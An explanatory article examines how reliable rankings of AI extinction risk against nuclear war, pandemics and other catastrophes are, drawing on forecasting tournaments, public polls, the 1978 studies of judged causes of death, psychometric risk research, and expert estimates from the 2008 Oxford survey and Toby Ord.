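# How reliable are rankings of AI risk against other catastrophes?

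## What a ranking of catastrophes claims and how it can be tested

A ranking of catastrophes lists hazards in order of how probable people judge them to be. A hazard is a possible cause of human extinction or mass death, such as nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change, an asteroid impact or artificial intelligence (AI). Rankings come from individual scholars, surveys of specialists, forecasting tournaments and opinion polls.

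Rankings disagree on whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to cause human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate record on short-range questions, judged AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, according to the summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Most polls of the public rank nuclear war higher. In YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), a US poll on beliefs about the end of the world, 51% of respondents put nuclear war among the most likely causes of human extinction, and 12% put robots or AI. YouGov's 2023 figures, which Rethink Priorities (2024) cites, show nuclear war ahead by a similar margin.

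The tournament and the polls differed in who answered, what they were asked about, what period the questions covered, and how the organisers combined the answers into one list. Any of these differences could produce the disagreement even if neither group misjudged the dangers.

### Outcomes, hazards and respondents

Extinction is the end of the human species, though some studies, including the XPT, also count a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020), so his figure for AI includes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost that potential.

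There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. The XPT defined it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, cites a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

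The order of risks can depend on the outcome being compared. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, but considers such a war unlikely to cause extinction directly. The AI scenario that researchers discuss most, in which people lose control of a system more capable than themselves, is more directly linked to extinction. A person can therefore consistently rank nuclear war first for global catastrophe and AI first for extinction, as the XPT superforecasters did.

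A ranking also depends on its time horizon. XPT participants answered for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and Ord for the century up to 2120, while YouGov specified no date. A hazard that depends on future technology becomes more likely relative to an older one as the horizon lengthens. For example, the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI for extinction by 2030, but below it for 2050 and 2100.

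Hazards also overlap. XPT participants who explained how AI might kill everyone mentioned nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens among the means, so a war started by an AI system could count under either heading. Ipsos (2026) found that 66% of people across 30 countries believe an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity, which is a concern about both AI and war. Some labels cover only part of the risk from AI. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* of 17 threats to human health; "malicious use" excludes a system that escapes control without anyone intending harm. Some rankings do not concern extinction. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*, reports a survey in which AI took third and seventh place among Americans' fears, but the fears were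 of damage to politics and to the economy.

The answers usually come from domain experts, superforecasters or the public. Domain experts answer only about the hazard they specialize in. Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, but Hadshar points out that there is little evidence that it extends to technical subjects such as AI, or to distant dates. The conditions also differ. XPT participants spent months writing out their reasons and trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, whereas the YouGov respondents ticked up to three boxes in a questionnaire that also covered many other subjects.

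### Order, ratio and level

A single ranking can contain three different claims. The order is which hazard ranks higher, the ratio is how many times higher, and the level is the probability assigned to each hazard. Someone who gives AI 10% and nuclear war 1% agrees on order and ratio with someone who gives them 0.01% and 0.001%, but the first person's probabilities are a thousand times higher.

People who work with these figures do run the claims together. Hadshar writes that Ord and the XPT superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks and differ only on their absolute size. The figures in the same summary do not bear this out for AI. Ord gives AI 10% and nuclear war 0.1%, a ratio of 100 to 1, against roughly 5 to 1 for the superforecasters. Both place AI above nuclear war, and the agreement goes no further than that. (Ord's wider outcome and later date may explain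 part of the gap.)

The 51% and 12% in the YouGov poll are shares of people, so their ratio does not measure how many times likelier anyone thinks nuclear war is. Each respondent could choose three hazards, so a hazard that everyone considered serious but placed fourth would score zero.

A simple model helps to keep the claims apart. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to the data discussed here:

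log(answer) = general level + stretch factor × standing of the hazard + remainder

The general level is how high a person's answers run across all hazards. Each hazard has a standing that is the same for everybody. The stretch factor, a positive number that varies by person, sets how far apart that person spreads the hazards. The remainder is what is left over for a given person and hazard. It may reflect real knowledge, a fixed prejudice or a writing mistake, and one answer is not enough to tell which. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so a move from 0.1% to 1% counts the same as a move from 1% to 10%.

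Subtracting the equation for nuclear war from the equation for AI gives:

log(AI ÷ nuclear war) = stretch factor × difference in standing + difference in remainders

The general level no longer appears. Suppose that, in base-10 logarithms, nuclear war has a standing of 0 and AI has a standing of 1, and that a person with a stretch factor of 1 and no remainders starts at 0.1% for nuclear war.

| Change | Nuclear war | AI | AI ÷ nuclear war |
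|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| General level ten times higher | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Stretch factor 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.32% | 3.2 |
| Remainder cuts AI to a fifth | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Stretch factor 0.5, and remainder cuts AI to a fifth | 0.1% | 0.063% | 0.63 |

A change in general level moves both answers but doesn't change their order or ratio. A stretch factor below one shrinks the ratio but keeps the order. Only a remainder can put nuclear war above AI, and only if it is larger than the gap between the two hazards. Compression still affects the order because it narrows that gap. In the last two rows, the same remainder leaves AI ahead when the ratio is 10 but puts nuclear war ahead when the ratio has shrunk to 3.2.

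Some evidence suggests that people differ in how high they rate catastrophic risks in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that XPT participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Two people can therefore disagree widely about the size of the dangers but rank them in much the same order.

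### From individual answers to a group's ranking

Published rankings mostly describe groups, and combining individual estimates can produce an order that most of the group's members disagree with. This can happen even with three people who each estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and of nuclear war.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.1% | 0.2% | Nuclear war |
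| Second person | 1% | 2% | Nuclear war |
| Third person | 30% | 0.5% | AI |
| Median | 1% | 0.5% | AI |

The median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted, is 1% for AI and 0.5% for nuclear war, which puts AI first by a factor of two. Yet two of the group's three members rank nuclear war first, each by a factor of two. This discrepancy arises because the medians come from different people. The second person gave the median answer for AI, and the third person gave the median answer for nuclear war.

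Averaging makes the gap larger, because the single answer of 30% raises the mean for AI to about 10%, against 0.9% for nuclear war. But the ranking reverses if we first divide each person's AI answer by their nuclear answer and then take the median. The ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 60, so the median is 0.5, which puts nuclear war first.

A person's general level of worry doesn't affect their own ranking, but it can also change the group's. Suppose the second person becomes ten times less worried about everything and answers 0.1% for AI and 0.2% for nuclear war, like the first. Nobody's own order has changed, but the medians are now 0.1% for AI and 0.2% for nuclear war, which reverses the group's order.

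The main XPT figures are medians, so a few extreme answers cannot move them far. But finding how many participants ranked AI above nuclear war requires each participant's answers on both risks, not just the two medians.

### Reliability, validity and four tests

A ranking is reliable if it stays the same under changes that should make no difference, such as the sequence in which the hazards appear or the choice between percentages and fractions. It is valid if it is correct. A tape measure missing its first centimetre is reliable but gets every length wrong, though you can still use it to find which of two planks is longer. Similarly, a group might misjudge the level of every risk but still rank the risks correctly.

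Nobody can directly check whether these rankings are valid, and some hazards are harder to assess than others. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites odds of 1 in 120,000 that one of that size will strike in the coming century. Advanced AI has no such record, and estimates of its risk rest mainly on expert judgement. Hazards that act together are harder still to assess, since a war might kill by leaving people unable to cope with a later pandemic. Ord claims only that his figures are the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to see some guesswork even in that. If each of two estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, a thousandfold gap between them would show which hazard is greater, but a fivefold gap would not.

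What remains are four indirect tests: rewording, coherence, agreement between groups, and accuracy on nearer questions.

Rewording means asking the same question in a different form. Ideally, researchers randomly assign each respondent to one version, so that any difference in the answers comes from the form. Rewording can expose anchoring, in which a number or range that respondents have just seen pulls their answers towards it. A person who has just read "50%" may put the probability of a danger at 5%, but would put it far lower after reading "1 in a million". If anchoring shifts the answers for all hazards equally, it raises or lowers the general level but does not change the order. If it draws every answer towards the same figure, it also shrinks the ratios between them.

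A person's answers are coherent if they fit together. Extinction cannot be more probable than an existential catastrophe, and the chance of extinction by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2050. Naming a cause should not make extinction seem likelier either, since extinction from AI is only one way of going extinct. Yet YouGov found in 2023 that people were more likely to say they were concerned about extinction when the question mentioned a possible cause. Answers can also show scale insensitivity, which means they change too little when the number of deaths, the probability or the length of time changes. For example, a respondent who gives 2% for extinction by 2050 and 2% again for 2100 implies that there is no risk of extinction between those dates. Passing these checks proves little by itself, because coherent answers can still be wrong.

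Agreement between groups is stronger evidence the more independently they formed their views. Hadshar questions the independence of superforecasters, who are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. If two groups give different probabilities for the same event, at least one of them is inaccurate, but the comparison doesn't show which. Discussion doesn't always resolve such disagreements. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument in the XPT did not materially change the forecasts of either specialists or superforecasters.

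The last test compares forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's shorter-range questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. This is the only one of the four tests that compares forecasts with events, but it depends on short-range skill carrying over to long-range questions, and there is little evidence so far that it does. Waiting for the catastrophe questions to resolve would barely help to show which group is more accurate. For extinction from AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the domain experts' was 0.02%, two hundred times higher. If no such extinction happens, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99.9999% and the experts 99.98%. Someone who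 thought the two forecasts equally credible beforehand should then favour the lower one by odds of only 1.0002 to 1.

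## Psychometric studies: comparing dangers whose death tolls are known

We have no record to check rankings of extinction risks against, but governments count ordinary deaths every year, and psychologists have used those counts to test how well people compare dangers. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) compared Americans' judgments of how often 41 causes of death occur with US health statistics from 1968 to 1973. Their experiments measured how well people judge which causes kill more, by what ratio, and how many people each cause kills.

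### Which of two causes kills more people?

The list included rare causes such as botulism, which killed about two Americans a year, common ones such as heart disease, which killed about 738,000, and broad categories such as all accidents. The researchers formed 106 pairs, in which the more common cause was between about 1.2 and about 100,000 times as common as the other. For each pair, participants decided which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen US resident in the next year, then estimated how many times more likely it was.

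The participants were 111 students at the University of Oregon and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose members the researchers considered some of the best-informed people in town. The students chose the right cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Accuracy depended on how far apart the two causes' death tolls were. The table averages the published results over pairs with similar true ratios. It leaves out the five pairs that included smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States.

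| True ratio | Number of pairs | Students correct | League members correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 22 | 50% | 51% |
| 1.9 to 2.4 | 11 | 58% | 65% |
| About 5 | 10 | 75% | 83% |
| About 10 | 10 | 73% | 81% |
| 15 to 22 | 11 | 76% | 85% |
| About 50 | 10 | 80% | 83% |
| About 100 | 10 | 82% | 87% |
| About 1,000 | 7 | 86% | 91% |
| 8,000 or more | 10 | 95% | 98% |

When one cause was less than twice as common as the other, people did about as well as if they had guessed. When it was about five times as common, three quarters of the students and five sixths of the League members were right, and accuracy improved only slowly at higher ratios.

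For catastrophes, we know the ratio that people judge, such as the superforecasters' five to one for AI over nuclear weapons, and want to know whether the order behind it is right. The 1978 results show roughly how often such an order was wrong for known causes of death. The students' average answer made one cause between 3 and 10 times as likely as the other in 25 pairs, and had the order wrong in 8 of them. For the League members, the order was wrong in 7 of 21 such pairs. (The average here is the geometric mean, so an answer ten times too high cancels one ten times too low.) The researchers had deliberately included many pairs of nearly equal frequency, so the error rate of about a third would not hold for every list. But the results show that a group can judge one cause to be several times as likely as another when it is actually less likely.

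Some of the mistakes were much larger. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet 80% of the students chose accidents as the more common cause of death, and their average answer was that accidents were about 25 times as common. Most students also thought botulism killed more people than lightning, which in fact killed 52 times as many. In other cases they ranked the causes correctly but badly misjudged the ratio. For example, they judged that car accidents caused 356 times as many deaths as diabetes, when the true ratio was 1.4.

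### Coherent answers that were wrong

These answers were very consistent with one another. The pairs contained 18 sets of three causes in which participants compared each cause with both of the others, and the typical participant gave consistent choices in 17 of them. In one set, the students judged on average that accidents caused 26 times as many deaths as stroke, and that stroke caused 10.5 times as many as emphysema, a lung disease. Multiplying those two figures gives about 276, close to the 269 the students gave when they compared accidents with emphysema directly. Yet they had accidents and stroke in the wrong order, since stroke actually killed more people.

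The two groups also agreed with each other. Across all pairs, the correlation between the students' average ratios and the League members' was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When one group overestimated a ratio, the other generally did too.

Without the mortality statistics, a researcher would have seen that both groups gave coherent answers and agreed with each other, but could not have known that they had put accidents and stroke in the wrong order. Coherence and agreement are two of the four indirect tests available for rankings of catastrophes, and people passed both here while making large errors. The agreement was perhaps weaker evidence than it looked, because both groups lived in or around Eugene, Oregon, and probably got much of their information from the same sources.

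### Compressed ratios and vivid deaths

Lichtenstein and colleagues separated the errors into two parts. One was compression, in which people's estimated ratios grew more slowly than the true ratios. On the line that best fitted the students' answers, a true ratio of 102,000 to 1 corresponded to an estimate of about 1,000 to 1. The League members compressed less. When the true ratio rose tenfold, their estimate rose about fivefold, a slope of 0.70 on logarithmic scales. This slope is a stretch factor like the one in the model of individual answers above, with each cause's true death rate as its standing.

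Compression might only mean that people dislike writing very large numbers. To check this, the researchers gave other students the same task with pairs of English words and pairs of occupations. For words, the students' ratios grew in proportion to the true ones, so they were willing to use large numbers when they knew the material. Their ratios for occupations were slightly compressed. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from experience, since people meet thousands of words a day, far fewer people at work, and very few deaths. They also suggest that the first pair participants saw may have acted as an anchor, since the first pair of causes of death had a much smaller judged ratio than the first pair of words or occupations. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

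The other part of the error concerned particular causes. Compared with other causes of similar frequency, people overestimated accidents, cancer, floods, tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated asthma, diabetes, tuberculosis, stroke and heart disease. In the model, these errors are remainders that most people share, and they put accidents above stroke in people's estimates.

The researchers' main explanation is the availability heuristic, an idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People judge how common something is by how easily they can remember or imagine examples of it, so anything that makes examples more memorable makes the thing seem more common. The researchers searched 184 days of the local newspaper for reports of each cause of death. Nineteen of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer, never appeared. The newspaper reported homicides almost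 ten times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people. When students estimated annual deaths directly, the amount of news coverage was the best of the eight measures the researchers tried for predicting which causes the students would overestimate.

News coverage probably does not fully explain the participants' errors. Young participants would have known few people who had died of stroke, and more who had died in car crashes. They may also have confused how often a condition kills the people who have it with how many deaths it causes overall. Asthma, for example, is rarely fatal, but it is so common that it killed about 1,900 Americans a year. Because these influences overlap and the study measured correlations, it could not determine how much each contributed. Participants' estimates followed the true death rates more closely than either news coverage or their own acquaintance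 with victims did, so they were not simply repeating the newspaper.

### Two reference numbers

The direct estimates came from a third experiment, which also tested anchoring. The researchers told 40 students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and told another 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were close to the truth. Each student then estimated the annual deaths from the other 40 causes. The researchers dropped four students who gave extreme answers. The table gives the average estimates for nine of the causes.

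| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, given motor accidents | Estimate, given electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Lung cancer | 75,850 | 9,723 | 9,806 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 91,285 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |
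| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 97,701 |

The students who saw the larger reference number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, and their estimate for the typical cause was about twice as high. A fully informed person would have given the same estimates whichever number they saw. The researchers tentatively attribute the difference to anchoring.

The two groups ranked the causes in nearly the same order overall, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.98 on logarithmic scales. But the causes' true frequencies differ by a factor of more than 800,000, and over such a wide range a correlation can stay high even when closely ranked causes swap places. The students given motor accidents put asthma above tornadoes and stroke above lung cancer, while those given electrocution reversed both pairs. The groups even disagreed about whether all accidents or all disease ranked first,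 although disease actually killed 15 times as many people.

The ratios changed more than the overall order did. The larger reference number often raised the estimates for rare causes by a factor of three to five, but hardly affected those for the most common causes. Students given the figure for motor accidents therefore judged all disease to be about 210 times as deadly as botulism, while those given the figure for electrocution judged it to be about 1,100 times as deadly. The true ratio was about 870,000.

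Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an earlier study with the same pattern, in which five people ranked accidents and crimes by frequency fairly well but estimated the frequencies poorly.

### Warning people about the bias

If availability causes the errors, telling people about it might help them correct their answers. In the first of two attempts, the researchers explained to 30 students that memorable and well-publicised deaths seem more common than they are, and asked them not to let this affect their answers. On 31 pairs, most of which earlier students had badly misjudged, the warned students did no better than students who weren't warned.

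The second attempt made the task easier. Students saw 19 pairs with the earlier group's average answer to each, were told that all 19 answers were seriously wrong, and only had to improve on them. Some also received an explanation of the likely causes of the errors, with worked examples. On average, 53.8% of the students with the explanation moved closer to the truth, against 52.4% of those without it. So even students who knew that an answer was wrong, and had been told the likely reasons, could hardly tell which way to change it.

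The researchers thought that a statistical correction might work better for compression. Someone who knows that people shrink a true ratio of 100,000 to 1,000 can scale their answers back up. But estimating the correction requires known true ratios, which nobody has for human extinction.

### Dread, unknown risk and nuclear power

In the 1978 experiments, participants estimated only how often each cause kills. People may consider more than that when they say how risky something is. Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic, who both worked on the experiments, helped develop the psychometric method in the same years to find out what else people consider. Participants rate many hazards on qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how well science understands it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

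Many of these qualities are correlated. For example, people who find a hazard uncontrollable often dread it too. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, finds such groups of related ratings and summarizes each group in a single score. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, describes two main factors. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the risk. It scores high on unknown risk if they see it as new, invisible, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science.

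Two hazards can therefore seem risky for different reasons. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, reports that people considered dynamite deadly but fairly controllable. They saw the risks of microwave ovens as voluntary and unlikely to be catastrophic, but also as poorly understood and delayed.

Nuclear power is the best-known case in which experts and lay people disagreed. When several groups ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk, League members and students put nuclear power first, while specialists in risk assessment put it twentieth. But Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Perceived risk*, found that the same lay groups estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list.

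Part of the explanation is that people considered disastrous years as well as average ones. A technology that kills almost nobody in most years could still kill many people in one accident. But disasters matter little for most of the thirty items, so this cannot explain the ratings as a whole, and the researchers turned to the qualities of the hazards. Experts and lay people largely agreed on these qualities. All the groups rated nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and dreaded. They differed in how much those qualities counted towards "risk". The experts' rankings followed annual deaths quite closely, and the lay rankings did not.

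Slovic concludes that lay people often lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts do, one that includes legitimate concerns experts leave out. People can reasonably object more strongly to a danger that others impose on them than to one they choose, even if both kill the same number of people. On this view, the public's ranking was not wrong, because they were ranking something different from what the experts ranked.

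This is a good defence of the nuclear power ranking, but not of the mistake about strokes and accidents, where people were asked about frequency and answered wrongly. It also doesn't help much when the question is how likely a hazard is to cause human extinction. Whether a risk is unfair or involuntary doesn't affect its probability, so if those qualities push a hazard up a ranking, the ranking is a poor guide to probability. They are more likely to influence answers when a poll asks which danger worries people most than when it asks for a percentage. The 1978 results suggest that even people who try to estimate frequency are influenced by how dramatic a cause of death is.

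### How people rate AI

Psychologists have applied only part of the method to AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them based in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a set of 71, which ranged from "AI promotes innovation" to "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each scenario was in the next ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how good or bad it was overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

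The public gave the scenarios an average risk rating of 35 and the experts 19, while the experts considered them more likely (25, against 13) and more useful. The two groups agreed more about which scenarios were likelier than others, with a correlation of 0.73 between their likelihood ratings across the 71 scenarios.

The exceptions included the scenarios closest to a catastrophe. The public considered "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" clearly more likely than the experts did. So the two groups can agree well over a long list of statements and still disagree on the few that matter for ranking existential dangers.

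The public's likelihood ratings also covered a narrower range than the experts'. This resembles the compression found in 1978, and Brauner and colleagues take it to mean that experts have a more detailed picture of what AI will and won't do. Chance may also have widened the experts' range, because averages over fewer people vary more. Each person rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated each scenario, compared with about 230 members of the public.

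Among the public, people who gave higher risk ratings tended to give lower usefulness ratings (a correlation of −0.64). The link was weaker among experts (−0.30). If a general liking or dislike of AI drives both ratings, AI's place on a list of dangers could fall as people come to find it useful, even if the danger stays the same. The study can't establish that liking or dislike drives both, partly because people rated different scenarios, and someone who happened to draw several grim ones would be likely to report high risk and low usefulness.

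The experts may also not represent the field, because the researchers recruited them through their own networks and email lists and asked them to pass the survey on. The survey did not measure dread or novelty. Every scenario was about AI, so the results cannot show how AI would rank against nuclear war or a pandemic.

### Belief in the end of the world

*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) covered several kinds of danger in a survey of 1,409 Americans from six religious groups, including people with no religion. The researchers had first developed a questionnaire on the end of the world in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. It measures how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans or a divine power will cause it, how much control they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or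 bad.

Participants then answered questions about one of five categories of global risk, which the researchers took from the World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the annual meeting in Davos. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) lists examples of each:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Economic | Debt crisis, supply chain collapse |
| Environmental | Natural disasters, failure to limit climate change |
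| Geopolitical | Nuclear war, collapse of states |
| Societal | Pandemic, loss of social cohesion |
| Technological | AI, disinformation |

People rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) describes these measures as spending 10% of US GDP, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

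About a third of the participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. Those who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. People who thought humans would cause the end were also more willing to support such measures, while those who expected a divine power to cause it were less willing. People who thought the end would be a good thing were also more willing to take extreme action against the risks, a result the researchers could not explain.

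The study offers a possible reason why some people worry more about everything. A person who thinks the end is near may give high ratings to AI, climate change and pandemics alike. According to StudyFinds, end-of-the-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were. That is substantial for a survey of attitudes, but most of the variation had other sources, and the study cannot show that the beliefs caused the ratings.

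However, nobody in the study ranked the five categories. According to Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one category. This has the advantage that people could not adjust their answers to fit the other categories, but it also means that no participant's answers show whether they thought AI was worse than nuclear war. Comparing the categories' average ratings would not show this either, because AI is grouped with disinformation, and nuclear war is grouped with the collapse of states.

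Matthew Billet, the lead researcher, told DW that some people took "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others took it to mean the collapse of civilisation, its transformation into a utopia or the physical destruction of the Earth. Two people who both expect the end in their lifetime may therefore expect quite different events, only some of which are existential catastrophes.

A study that asked the same people to rate AI, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids for dread, novelty and probability would come closer to explaining the rankings. Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* describes a similar project, which will examine how the public perceives the risk from hazards such as supervolcanoes, asteroids, nuclear war, bioweapons and AI.

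### From familiar deaths to events without precedent

The compression in the 1978 experiments may well also affect estimates of catastrophic risks, perhaps more strongly. If it comes from lack of experience, it should be worst for events that nobody has experienced. People would then judge the probabilities of an asteroid impact and an AI catastrophe to be closer together than they are, whichever is more likely, and would tend to overestimate the least likely hazards. If it comes from anchoring, its strength will depend on what people see first, which varies between surveys.

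It is harder to predict how availability affects judgments of AI risk, because nobody can remember a human extinction. People in the 1978 experiments could recall actual deaths, even if the news gave them a distorted sample. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) cites an argument that people who rely on memorable examples will neglect new kinds of risk, and major catastrophes in general because they are rare. For nuclear war, people have the examples of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and most have lived through a pandemic. If that argument is right, the public underestimates the risk from AI compared with both, which would fit the YouGov poll, where far more people chose nuclear war than AI as a likely cause of extinction.

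But availability also covers what people can easily imagine, and stories about machines turning on their makers are familiar. Brauner and colleagues cite an analysis of newspaper headlines that found the press often presents AI as autonomous and beyond human control, and that the tone became more negative after the release of ChatGPT. If vivid stories matter more than remembered events, people may overestimate the risk from AI instead. The researchers could check judgments about causes of death against statistics and see which way the error went, but there is nothing to check judgments about AI against, so availability can explain a high ranking or a low one equally well. It is a reason to distrust the public's ranking, but it doesn't show how to correct it.

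Surveys could test whether news coverage drives the ranking. If it does, AI should move up the list when the press reports more on its dangers, even in months when the dangers themselves haven't changed.

The participants in the 1978 experiments were students and local volunteers who answered quickly and from memory, which limits how far the results apply to specialists. A forecaster who spends months on a question can look up evidence and build an argument instead of relying on what comes to mind. For ordinary causes of death, that would remove most of the errors, since the right answers are in published tables. No such table exists for extinction, so even the most careful forecaster has to judge at some point how plausible a story about the future is. We can't tell from the 1978 experiments whether ease of imagination affects that judgment as strongly as it affected the participants' answers.

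The order of the causes was the most robust part of the 1978 answers, in large part because the list was so broad that some causes were hundreds of thousands of times as common as others. Few people thought that fireworks killed more Americans than heart disease. A list of catastrophes may have some gaps of that size, for example between a large asteroid and the more worrying human-made hazards, and people can perhaps rank those correctly. But the gap between AI and nuclear war is probably much smaller on most estimates. The students and League members most often got the order wrong when the gaps were smaller, even though every cause on their list had killed people and those deaths had been counted.

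## Lists drawn up by specialists: Oxford 2008, Toby Ord 2020 and the World Economic Forum 2026

People who study catastrophes know far more about the hazards than the students in Oregon knew about causes of death. Two of their lists, a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford and the table in Ord's *The Precipice*, give probabilities for AI and other dangers. AI comes first in Ord's table and joint first for extinction in the Oxford survey. The World Economic Forum's 2026 survey gives no probabilities, but ranks AI 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten.

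### The Oxford survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire that the two circulated among the participants. For eight kinds of disaster, participants gave their best guess at the chance of at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths and human extinction before 2100. The table gives the median answers.

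| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
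| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

(Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom.) AI's rank rises with the number of deaths specified in the question. Answers from the same people on the same form place it seventh of the eight hazards for a million deaths, joint fifth for a billion and joint first for extinction.

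A formula from Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, helps to explain the change. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, splits the probability of an existential catastrophe into two factors:

probability of existential catastrophe = P1 × P2

P1 is the chance that the initial disaster happens, and P2 is the chance that it then becomes severe enough to count as existential. Suppose the initial disaster kills a million people and the threshold is extinction. For nuclear war, P1 is 30% and P2 is 1 ÷ 30, or about 3%. For AI, P1 is 10% and P2 is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. These figures are rough because the medians may come from different people. The participants thought AI was a third as likely as nuclear war to kill a million people, but about fifteen times as likely to kill everyone if it did.

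The survey's estimate of extinction risk is therefore five times as high for AI as for nuclear war only because of P2. Someone who accepted the rest of the survey but thought only one in ten such AI disasters would end in extinction would put both hazards at 1%. Yet P2 is the harder factor to estimate. As Baum points out, it requires analysing how well the survivors would cope, which is different from estimating how often wars or accidents start.

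Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with skepticism. They expected several biases to affect the answers, including availability and the unpacking effect, in which splitting a category into named parts raises its judged probability. They also left out blank answers, although some people may have left a box blank to mean zero. For example, if five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median is 5%, but if two more left the box blank because they saw no risk, the true median is 1%. Leaving out blanks would inflate the figures most for hazards that many participants dismissed as science fiction, which in 2008 probably meant AI and nanotechnology.

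Sandberg and Bostrom plot the individual answers as dots but do not state how many people answered or give margins of error, so nobody can say whether the 5% for AI differs reliably from the 4% for all wars.

### Ord's table

Ord gives his best estimate for each hazard over the hundred years to 2120. The next table compares his figures with the Oxford medians for extinction and with figures from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation. Aird (2020) includes the report's figures in a database of published estimates. Pamlin and Armstrong counted human extinction and any permanent collapse of civilisation.

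| Hazard | Oxford 2008 | Pamlin and Armstrong 2015 | Ord 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 0–10% | 10% (1 in 10) |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 0.0001% | 3% (1 in 30) |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| Climate change | – | 0.01% | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
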